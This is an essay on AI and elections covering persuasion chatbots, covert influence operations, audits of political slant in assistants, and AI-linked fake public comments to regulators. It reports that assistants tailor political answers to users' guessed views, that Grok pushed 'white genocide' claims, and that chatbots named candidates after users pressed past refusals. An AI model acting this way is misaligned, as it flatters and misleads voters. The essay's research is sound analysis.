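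The conversations are also private, so they do badly on Hamilton's test that arguments be open to all. Voters can struggle to tell who is behind them. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told Javaid that even if a chatbot claimed to give her good information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that".

The first post-election studies mostly look at assistants that voters choose to consult. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) found that ChatGPT's answers slanted slightly towards the user's own party. These assistants matter for the chain because their owners don't have to pay to start a conversation with voters.

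### Covert operations

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Companies that run chatbots can sometimes see the plans and drafts for these operations, because the operators type them into the chatbot.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), published on 8 October, describes one Russian operation and one Iranian one. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the organisation hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. They seem to have written much of its published research themselves. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and they used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents.

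Some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials denied them, so the operation did get attention. But forged documents persuade by looking like evidence, and the operators needed only a few convincing ones. The denials also show only that officials noticed the claims, not whether the public believed them.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that they produced nearly 100 articles, which appeared in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write large numbers of social media comments. LLMs make this kind of mass commenting much cheaper, but the comments seem to have drawn little attention. The articles were more successful because real outlets published them. This fits Denter and Ginzburg's model, in which fakes gain credibility from the genuine reports they imitate.

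An earlier Russian campaign seems to have been less successful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed expert institute based in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index that rated Russia favourably on "sovereignty". Although elaborate, the campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

These reports probably miss the most careful operators. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, but operators can run a persuasive open model on a laptop. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in reporting that it catches these campaigns before they do much damage. Still, if easily generated text were enough to win a large audience, some of the operations OpenAI caught should have won one.

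### The sceptical case

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly exaggerated the effect of generative AI on elections. They begin with evidence that ordinary campaigning achieves little. Candidates, parties and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Yet an analysis of 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others, found that contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and the advertisements had only small effects on turnout.

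Simon and Altay think these results are unsurprising. Most voters have long-standing loyalties and are more likely to reject true news than to believe false news. People who want misinformation can already find plenty of it, so producing more won't create more demand. Better fakes won't make much difference either, because people judge a video largely by who shared it and would take a blurry clip from the BBC more seriously than a flawless one from a stranger.

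AI makes messages cheaper to write but not to deliver. Personalised messages need accurate data about each voter, which campaigns often don't have, and voters tend to dislike messages that are too obviously tailored. Campaigns are also slow to change their habits. In 2024, most US campaign teams that used AI used it for routine work such as drafting emails.

Evidence from 2024 seems to support them. Fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India contained AI-generated content. During the UK general election, researchers counted only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people). Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections. Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed huge numbers of voters, the results should have differed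 noticeably from the polls.

These counts are much better evidence about fake images and audio than about text. Fact-checkers can often show that a video is fake, but readers in the message experiments couldn't tell LLM text from human text, and fact-checkers have nothing to flag in a message that is accurate but one-sided. A small effect also wouldn't show up in the polls, since the 500 converts in the example are 0.05% of the voters contacted. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

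### Whether rival messages cancel out

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, gives another reason not to worry: a voter persuaded by one side will probably also hear from the other, especially during an election campaign, and whatever led the voter to their original view is likely to influence them again.

The argument that rival campaigns cancel each other out is separate from the argument that persuasion hardly works, and the field experiments don't support it. A rival's messages reach both the voters a campaign contacts and those it doesn't, so they can't explain why the two groups end up voting the same way. On average, one more contact made no difference. Perhaps voters who have already heard a lot from both sides stop listening, but then the extra contact has no effect for a rival to cancel.

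If chatbots do persuade people, the two sides' effects cancel out only when both have similar reach. Suppose the rival in the example texts only 200,000 voters. It keeps 100 converts and the larger campaign keeps 500, so the larger campaign is 400 ahead. The imbalance is worse if only one side has a good chatbot, which is also the most worrying case in Kunievsky's model.

Two campaigns' chatbots could also damage deliberation even if their effects on the vote cancel out. If both campaigns text everyone, some voters may weigh the two cases against each other. But if each campaign's chatbot talks mainly to that campaign's supporters, the two groups could move further apart.

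### Small races and better chatbots

Simon and Altay allow that AI content could matter more where few messages circulate, though they don't see why it would do better than other content. In the experiments, opposing chatbots produced a much larger gap among undecided voters on a Massachusetts ballot question than among supporters of Harris and Trump, probably because most people hadn't thought much about the ballot question. AI content might matter more where few messages circulate for the same reason.

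For example, suppose one side in a town council election texts all 20,000 voters in the final week, and 2% of them, or 400 people, talk to its chatbot. They know little about the candidates, so 20% of them, or 80 people, change their view, and the election comes too soon for them to change back. If half of those 80 vote and total turnout is only 4,000, people the chatbot persuaded cast 1% of the votes. That could decide a close race, and the other candidate may not be able to afford a chatbot.

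The example could easily be too optimistic, since people who don't care about the town council may not want to text a chatbot about it. In Wisconsin, Defend Our Courts used a chatbot partly because most voters were still unsure whom to support less than two months before the election. Even then, only about 1% replied.

The newer conversation experiments weaken one part of the sceptical case. In July 2025, Simon and Altay could reasonably write that LLMs were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. Since then, chatbots have proved more persuasive than both campaign videos and elite debaters. More campaigns are also using AI to talk to voters in real time. Only a handful tried it in 2024, but by mid-2026 a single firm had about 50 clients doing so. Campaigns still have to get people to talk to the chatbots, though. If a better chatbot converts one and a half times as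 many people, the original example ends with 750 converts per million voters instead of 500.

Chatbots may be more useful for getting existing supporters to act. In the petition experiments, they increased signatures mostly among people who already agreed. A campaign that used them this way would avoid the hardest part of persuasion. But it would still need supporters to reply, and voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

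For now, the sceptics are probably right about large national elections, where voters have firm views and both sides have money. Their evidence is much less informative about primaries, ballot questions and local races, where a few hundred votes are also most likely to change the result.

### Rules on AI campaigning

No US federal law governs the use of AI in elections, as Bode and Groome noted after the midterms, but some older rules still apply. TNOnline reports that the Federal Election Commission considered regulating deepfakes but decided in 2024 that its existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" already covered them. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in automated phone calls after New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them to skip their primary.

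By May 2026, 29 states had either banned political deepfakes or required campaigns to label them, according to KSL. Minnesota and Texas ban them for a period before an election. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* describes laws that vary by state, with many states stricter about deceptive advertisements than about obvious satire. These laws cover fake pictures, videos and voices, so they mostly don't affect a chatbot that argues in text.

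Only a few states have rules on disclosing AI use in campaigns. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information. In *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, Chiacchiaro (2025) recommends requiring campaigns everywhere to disclose their use of generative AI. Any such law would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech especially strongly.

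The European Union has broader rules. The AI Act's chatbot disclosure rule has been in force since August 2026, and a separate regulation, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and name who paid for them. Judging by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, naming the sponsor might weaken a chatbot's persuasion more than an AI label does, though the disclosure that worked in that experiment also revealed the chatbot's instructions.

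The AI Act also treats systems designed to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. It exempts tools that only help organise a campaign behind the scenes. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so they may not apply to European campaign chatbots until then.

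## Tests of slant in everyday assistants: the influence of those who own the models

People already use everyday assistants such as ChatGPT to look things up or get help with a letter, whereas a campaign has to persuade them to use its chatbot. If an assistant tends to favour one side, it could change the minds of people who never asked for an argument. That would give the companies that own the most popular assistants a kind of influence that campaigns cannot buy.

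### Where a slant comes from

A model can pick up a slant at every stage of development. It absorbs views that are common in the text it learns from, and post-training pushes it towards the answers that human raters prefer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) points out that someone therefore has to decide what counts as a good answer to a political question. Companies write rules for this, and the raters also use their own judgement. The company can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation and that users don't normally see.

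In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found signs that post-training can strengthen a slant. They had each model choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times. Mixtral chose Biden 47 times before post-training and every time afterwards. Llama 3 went from 85 to 100, and Qwen chose Biden every time in both versions. Post-training also tends to make a model's answers more uniform, so 100 out of 100 could be a mild preference that the model repeats. But the models also described Biden's policies more warmly than Trump's in open-ended answers, and that gap was wider after post-training. Potter and colleagues couldn't tell which part of post-training was responsible, and the companies may not have intended the effect.

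A few companies make these choices for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, according to Timoneda, though the two companies count users differently. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimates that 70% to 85% of people who asked a chatbot about Republicans, Democrats or the midterms used ChatGPT. Evertune sells this kind of data, which is a reason to treat its estimate with some caution.

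If 5 million voters ask one assistant about a race and its slant changes one vote in 200, it changes 25,000 votes. A campaign that gets one reply for every 100 texts would have to send 500 million texts to have 5 million conversations. This is the case in Kunievsky's model where only one side can persuade people cheaply.

### Asking models political questions

The simplest way to test a model for slant is to give it a political questionnaire. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 1,540 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They then compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. All six models were closer to the Democrats, but only on 57% to 63% of the questions. The share rose to between 70% and 77% on the 500 questions that divide the parties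 most.

The researchers then added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The models were now closer to the Democrats on only 14% to 43% of those 500 questions. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the range was 85% to 93%. The same model can therefore look left-wing or right-wing on a questionnaire, depending on the politics the questioner claims to have.

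Even the left lean under ordinary conditions may be partly sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, without saying who the questioner was, and the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. They usually guessed that the questioner was a researcher or pollster. The researchers also argue that the models were adapting to their audience because those that started furthest left moved furthest right for a Republican. This evidence is weaker, because a change measured from the starting point tends to be larger for models that start further out, whatever the cause, and there were only six models.

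Timoneda made the test more like ordinary use. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, an invented user revealed their views in small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. These are the results for abortion, where 0 means it should be illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases:

| Assistant | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average position, by type of user |
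|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

If refusals count as 5, every assistant except GPT-5.5 appears centrist on average, despite large differences in how they responded. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in 5% or less of its answers to anyone else. When Grok answered, it sided with conservatives. It also gave answers about climate change that were less scientific to people who doubted the science, and took their side outright in roughly a quarter of cases.

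All six assistants condemned Nazism to everyone and agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Since they can all adapt their answers to the user, whether they do so on abortion depends on how their companies built them.

Some of these figures come from few answers; Grok, for example, took a position on abortion only 122 times. Timoneda also tested the commercial models through the access that companies sell to software developers. As de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) explain in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, this route may leave out the standing instructions and election safeguards in the apps that voters use. An audit done this way can therefore miss the parts of the product that a company can change most easily.

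Other audits suggest that the size of the slant depends a lot on how researchers measure it. *Large Means Left* (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties, and found a lean towards left-wing parties that was strongest in larger models. The language of the questions also changed the answers. But Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which models that leaned left on questionnaires chose like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Perhaps this is because referendums present concrete proposals, with costs and details, which leave less room for simply agreeing with a fine-sounding principle.

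A model can also be slanted in what it refuses to discuss. In research that Timoneda describes, Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian, but only 19% of those asked in English. Someone who asked only in Russian would not have seen this difference.

### Whether a slanted assistant changes minds

Potter and colleagues tested whether users adopt an assistant's views, which an audit can't show. Their study involved 935 registered US voters and took place before Biden left the 2024 race. They assigned 695 of the voters to discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, but all three tended to favour Biden. Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. About 24% of neutral voters moved towards him, and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became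 less sure of their choice.

This is a surprisingly large change. A voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes, so about 2 points of support moved. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment later that year, chatbots trying to persuade people moved them only about 1.5 points each way. The candidates and measures differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But the growth in Biden's lead is a before-and-after change, and it could partly reflect what people learned about the policies rather than the models' slant. Neutral voters moved more when the model had been more favourable to Biden, though Potter and colleagues say they can't identify what caused the shift.

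Researchers have better control when they create the slant themselves. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) used deliberately partisan models and asked people about political issues they knew little about. Potter and colleagues report that people's decisions moved toward the model's ideology. The effect may be smaller on familiar issues such as abortion or immigration, where people have more to weigh against a slanted answer.

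### Slanted help with writing

Someone who uses an assistant to write may be even less prepared for persuasion, since the words are supposed to be their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Its suggestions changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

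*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* notes that results for this kind of writing aid are mixed, with some experiments finding no influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how the influence can work. Participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they would see. A person writing to the council about a new road might agree with three suggested points in favour of the road and never think of the points against it.

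In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people reviewed films with a tool that pushed them towards praise or criticism. Those who disagreed with the slant could tell that the tool was biased, while those who already agreed with it noticed nothing until the researchers told them. This makes user reports an unreliable way to detect a slant, because the people it suits are unlikely to complain. But the same pattern also limits the harm, since the people a slant would have to convert are the most likely to notice it.

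An assistant can distort how people's opinions come across without favouring a party. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI, and 11,091 others read the results. Readers judged the writers to be more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these changes when they learned about them, but still preferred the AI version. The researchers trained a model to distort less, but people accepted its text less often. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason not to reduce the distortion.

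### Asking a chatbot how to vote

By the 2026 midterms, some Americans were asking assistants whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to fill it in. Claude declined, but when she asked for progressive groups' recommendations and help with tactical voting, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Georgia, got ChatGPT to name a candidate by asking it to go by the candidates' voting records. He said he "felt a bit lazy for not doing more".

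It is hard to say how common this is. About half of US adults use chatbots, and McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that 42% of those users search for information with them. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* gives about the same percentage for all adults, which would be twice as many people. Bode and Groome cite a survey in which only 8% of adults had used chatbots for politics in the 2026 election. Anthropic says that users asked who or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week of September. However, de la Fuente and colleagues report that about 60% of Americans say they read AI summaries in search results, and some of those summaries must be about candidates.

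Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises two tests behind McQue's report. In one, the public broadcaster NPR posed as three New York voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. None gave the independent a list. OpenAI objected that most people don't try to get round a refusal, but Taylor and Johnson did so without any training.

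The lists matched what each voter had asked for, so they aren't evidence that the owners favour a party. They fit the audits, where the chatbots mostly leaned towards the user. A researcher quoted in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) worries that people will leave such conversations more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world". A researcher on an MIT audit of 16 million election answers suggested to Fortune (2025) that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the user's follow-up questions shape the rest.

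The other test, by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, asked seven chatbots about voting procedures in October. About 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date, and about 6% could have led someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. In June, De la Fuente and colleagues had asked six models about ten states and found that 12% of English answers were wrong or out of date and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study that asked about news as well as procedures and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers.

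Chatbot errors, such as a wrong deadline, can hurt one group more than another even when nobody intends it. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. If Spanish speakers in a district mostly vote one way, that side will lose more votes because of the chatbots' mistakes.

Assistants also do some things well. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, no model endorsed false claims about election fraud more than 4% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false foreign narratives tested. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The New York Times (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer) that most voters wouldn't otherwise spend hours researching their choices. For someone who would have voted on name recognition, a slightly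 slanted summary may be an improvement.

Velez also thinks that current chatbots help candidates who appear often in local news and on social media. Campaigns have started publishing material in formats that chatbots tend to pick up, such as bullet points. People other than an assistant's owner can therefore also tilt its answers.

### When a company changes the instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had broken company policy by making an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop staff changing them without a review.

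Users noticed this change quickly because it was clumsy. An instruction to mention the costs of a tax before its benefits would probably have gone unnoticed.

Timoneda found a later change in Grok that was much harder to see. In February 2026, on the few occasions when Grok 3 took a position on abortion, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. In July, Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7, while strong conservatives got 0.8. It still agreed with conservatives but no longer agreed with liberals. With refusals counted as 5, however, its overall average only fell from 5.1 to 4.7. The shift matches Musk's public complaints about "woke" AI, but Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it.

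Companies also use standing instructions to fix problems. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to improve its answers to people seeking voting advice. The change may well have made Claude more neutral, but there seems to be no published comparison of its answers before and after.

### Who could notice, and who could punish

Users see only their own conversations, so they can't tell when somebody else gets a different answer. Researchers who ask a chatbot to choose between two candidates 10,000 times can measure how often it picks each one to within about 1 percentage point, but they have to guess which questions to ask and which users to imitate. Testing 100 questions with five kinds of user, 50 times each, takes 25,000 conversations, and the researchers would have to repeat them for every new version. They also have to collect the answers before a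 model is withdrawn. Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only by using transcripts saved in February, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

Detecting a slant does not prove that it is systematic. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu interviewed MIT researchers who had found that answers varied by user but who said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias.

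Accountability in Bovens's sense also needs a forum with some power, and outside auditors can only ask companies to make changes. AlgorithmWatch collected 598,717 chatbot answers around three German state elections in September 2024 and told the companies about the problems it had found after the first two elections. By the third, only Microsoft's answers had changed. The other companies faced no penalty for leaving their answers unchanged, though three weeks is also a short time to fix a model.

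Governments could penalise slant, but they could also use that power to demand the slant they prefer. China requires AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", as Timoneda notes, while the EU's obligations for general-purpose models cover transparency and systemic risk, not political content.

Competition lets users switch assistants, and Timoneda's results show that the assistants differ. But people can only leave over a slant they have noticed, and many may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Competition would then do more to prevent one company from pushing everyone in the same direction than to produce balanced answers. Competition is also weak if Evertune is right that most political questions go to ChatGPT.

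Published rules help because critics can check whether companies follow them. OpenAI's rules at the time of Timoneda's tests barred its models from having an agenda, yet GPT-5.5 gave strongly liberal users a clear pro-choice answer and strong conservatives a compromise. Neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's published policy on even-handedness covered how a model should treat a user whose politics it has guessed. Timoneda suggests that companies publish figures with each new model showing which users it answers and how much its answers change depending on the user. This would cost companies little, and outsiders could repeat the tests.

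These safeguards can probably catch a crude slant on a famous issue, but they are much less likely to catch one that serves the model's owner. Most audits use questions that divide political parties, while an AI company may care more about its taxes, its data centres or a bill to regulate it, and few voters have firm views on those. Auditors could ask every major assistant about each company's interests and compare the answers. If one assistant's answers are noticeably more favourable to its owner than other assistants' answers are, the cause is unlikely to be the training text, which the assistants largely share.

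## Trials and cases: can officials tell who is writing to them?

An official who opens an email from an apparent constituent can't see whether an LLM wrote it or whether the constituent exists, whereas people who ask an assistant for help know they are using software. If officials often get this wrong, they will respond to invented people.

### An experiment with 32,398 emails

The best-known test dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (2023), had undergraduates write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3 on those letters and had it write new ones. Then they sent 32,398 emails, some by the students and some by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 US state legislators,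 four or five to each.

Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails about 2 percentage points less often than to the students' emails. With that many emails, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1 point, so the legislators were probably noticing some difference. The reply rates were almost the same on gun control and health care. GPT-3's rate was slightly higher on education, though that could be chance, and about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Each issue had only about 5,400 emails if they were evenly divided, so a real gap of a point or two on the first three issues could have gone undetected.

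Some of GPT-3's letters contained mistakes that a current model would be unlikely to make. In one letter, "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. GPT-3 also had trouble sticking to one political position, especially when arguing for gun rights. Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to watch for bland writing and for letters with no details about the district, but an LLM with web search can now add local details in seconds.

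Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that some legislators sent personal replies to other AI-written letters. One of GPT-3's letters was supposedly from a 15-year-old girl whose friend had become pregnant.

A reply is a weak measure of influence. It may be standard text that an aide sends without thinking about the policy, and a legislator who doesn't reply may still count the letter's sender as one more voter against a bill. Kreps and Kriner didn't measure whether the letters changed anyone's vote or position.

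Students wrote the human letters for the experiment, so a legislator who was good at spotting fakes would have ignored both these and GPT-3's letters, and the reply rates would still have been similar. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 was nearly as good as a student at passing for a constituent. To find out whether officials can recognise real constituents, researchers would have to include letters that constituents had sent.

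Legislators in 2020 also had little reason to suspect that software had written to them. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study how political communication changes once people know this is possible, in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*.

### The 2017 flood

A trial that sends each legislator four or five emails can't show what happens when thousands arrive at once. Officials had already faced mass submissions in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 21.7 million comments on its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. According to Kreps and Kriner, an astroturfing campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million of the comments, and one college student who supported it produced 7 million with an automated script. Together, these make up about 70% of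 the total.

The fakes were easy to detect because they reused the same wording. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of all submissions. As Kreps pointed out to Gothamist, an LLM can word every message differently, so an agency could no longer find a campaign like this by looking for copies.

### Southern California's gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years preparing two rules to move the region from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura, 2026) reports that the rules set targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, with fees of $50 to $500 on gas appliances. People could still have bought gas heaters. The agency estimated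 that the rules would save about 2,500 lives, as well as $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053.

A California air district received more than 20,000 emails opposing rules on its agenda, where an item usually gets fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026), Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C. company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

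Some of the emails were odd. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, though this might be innocent, since the platform sends letters for its users.

The agency contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Only five answered. Two said they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

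Five answers, three of them denials, are too few to estimate what share of the emails were fake. Even if those five people were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They may well not have been a random sample, since somebody who is angry to find their name on a stranger's letter has more reason to answer than somebody who sent one. Some denials could also be mistaken, because people can forget that they clicked on a button months earlier. About 100 answers would have narrowed the margin of error to 10 points either way, but at that response rate the agency would have had to contact more than 3,000 people. The agency says it can't draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

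On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. It sent them back to a committee and, as of March 2026, had not set a date to reconsider them.

### Whether the emails decided the vote

In a sponsored article in a trade magazine for campaign professionals, Klink said that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference". When the Los Angeles Times asked about the campaign's emails, he called them an important part of a larger effort, in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. He had reason to exaggerate to potential clients and to be more modest with an investigative reporter.

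People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. An environmental law centre's communications director watched the meeting online and wrote in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One of them, Carlos Rodriguez, said some of his constituents were ready to run him out of town.

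But the board was also under other pressure. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and as far as the Legal Planet writer could tell, all the speakers were real, including the many who opposed the rules. The region's gas utility, SoCalGas, had campaigned against the rules with its allies and encouraged mayors to do the same. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. In the weeks before the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

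If one opponent had voted the other way, the result would have been a tie. A small effect could therefore have defeated the rules, but nobody has shown that the emails changed any member's vote.

### What is still unknown

Nobody outside the campaign knows whether AI wrote the emails. Early reports described them as AI-generated, but the Los Angeles Times also wrote that it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since told Takemura that the company didn't use AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of this denial.

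It is also unclear how many of the people named on the emails had agreed to send them. Clevinger says CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If 20,000 of them sent one email each, the response rate was 4%. That is well above the roughly 1% who reply to campaign chatbots, but believable, because approving a ready-made letter takes less effort than having a conversation. Klink also mentioned two rounds of outreach, so some people may have written twice. Clevinger's account could be true of most of the emails even if some names were forged.

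Whether a resident consented to a letter matters more here than whether AI wrote it. The board still learns something true about a resident who reads an LLM's draft and agrees to send it, but anyone who signs a stranger's name to a letter deceives the board, even if they wrote it by hand.

Klink didn't tell the Los Angeles Times who paid for the campaign or what it cost. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include SoCalGas's parent company, Sempra. This doesn't show that Sempra paid for the emails.

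An investigation could answer most of these questions. California Environmental Voters, a campaign group, joined other advocates in asking the state's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to find out who funded the emails, whose identities they used and whether anyone broke the law. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and none seems to have been announced by early December.

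### Other suspicious letters

In the other case covered by the officials' letter, the San Francisco Bay Area's air district was considering when to enforce a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters raising concerns about the rule. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, paid for them. The district's staff later recommended a one-year delay. Ten people whose names were on opposition comments told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never sent them.

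According to lobbying records, the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council wouldn't tell Green what the money was for. The payment came after the emails the Chronicle investigated, which date from 2025.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline, but the constituents they wrote to hadn't sent the emails and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. Kreps and Kriner's experiment counted a reply as a sign that a letter had fooled someone, whereas these commissioners learned by replying that the constituents hadn't sent the emails.

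SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that Ohio's regulators have done little about apparently fake comments that promote fossil fuels and oppose renewable energy.

These cases were discovered because somebody checked, so they can't show how common forgery is. All of them concern energy or air pollution, perhaps because environmental groups and reporters were looking there.

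### What comments change

Forged comments matter only if comments can change what an agency does. US federal agencies make most of their rules through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments and must answer the significant ones. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, including 30.6 million sent to the FCC. The researchers used LLMs to split the comments into separate claims and match each claim to the part of the rule it was about.

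When an agency reworded a provision, it adopted language directly from about 11% of the comments on that provision and paraphrased another 12%. When it added a new provision, it adopted language from 26% of the related comments and paraphrased 32%.

These figures cover only provisions that changed. Agencies left unchanged about 87% of the provisions the researchers could trace from a proposal into the final rule, so a typical comment has a much smaller chance of success. People checked a sample of the supposed borrowings and confirmed 80% of them. An agency might also have been planning a change before it read the comment. Still, agencies used a comment's wording 74% of the time when they said they agreed with it and under 3% when they said they disagreed, which suggests that most of the matches were not coincidences.

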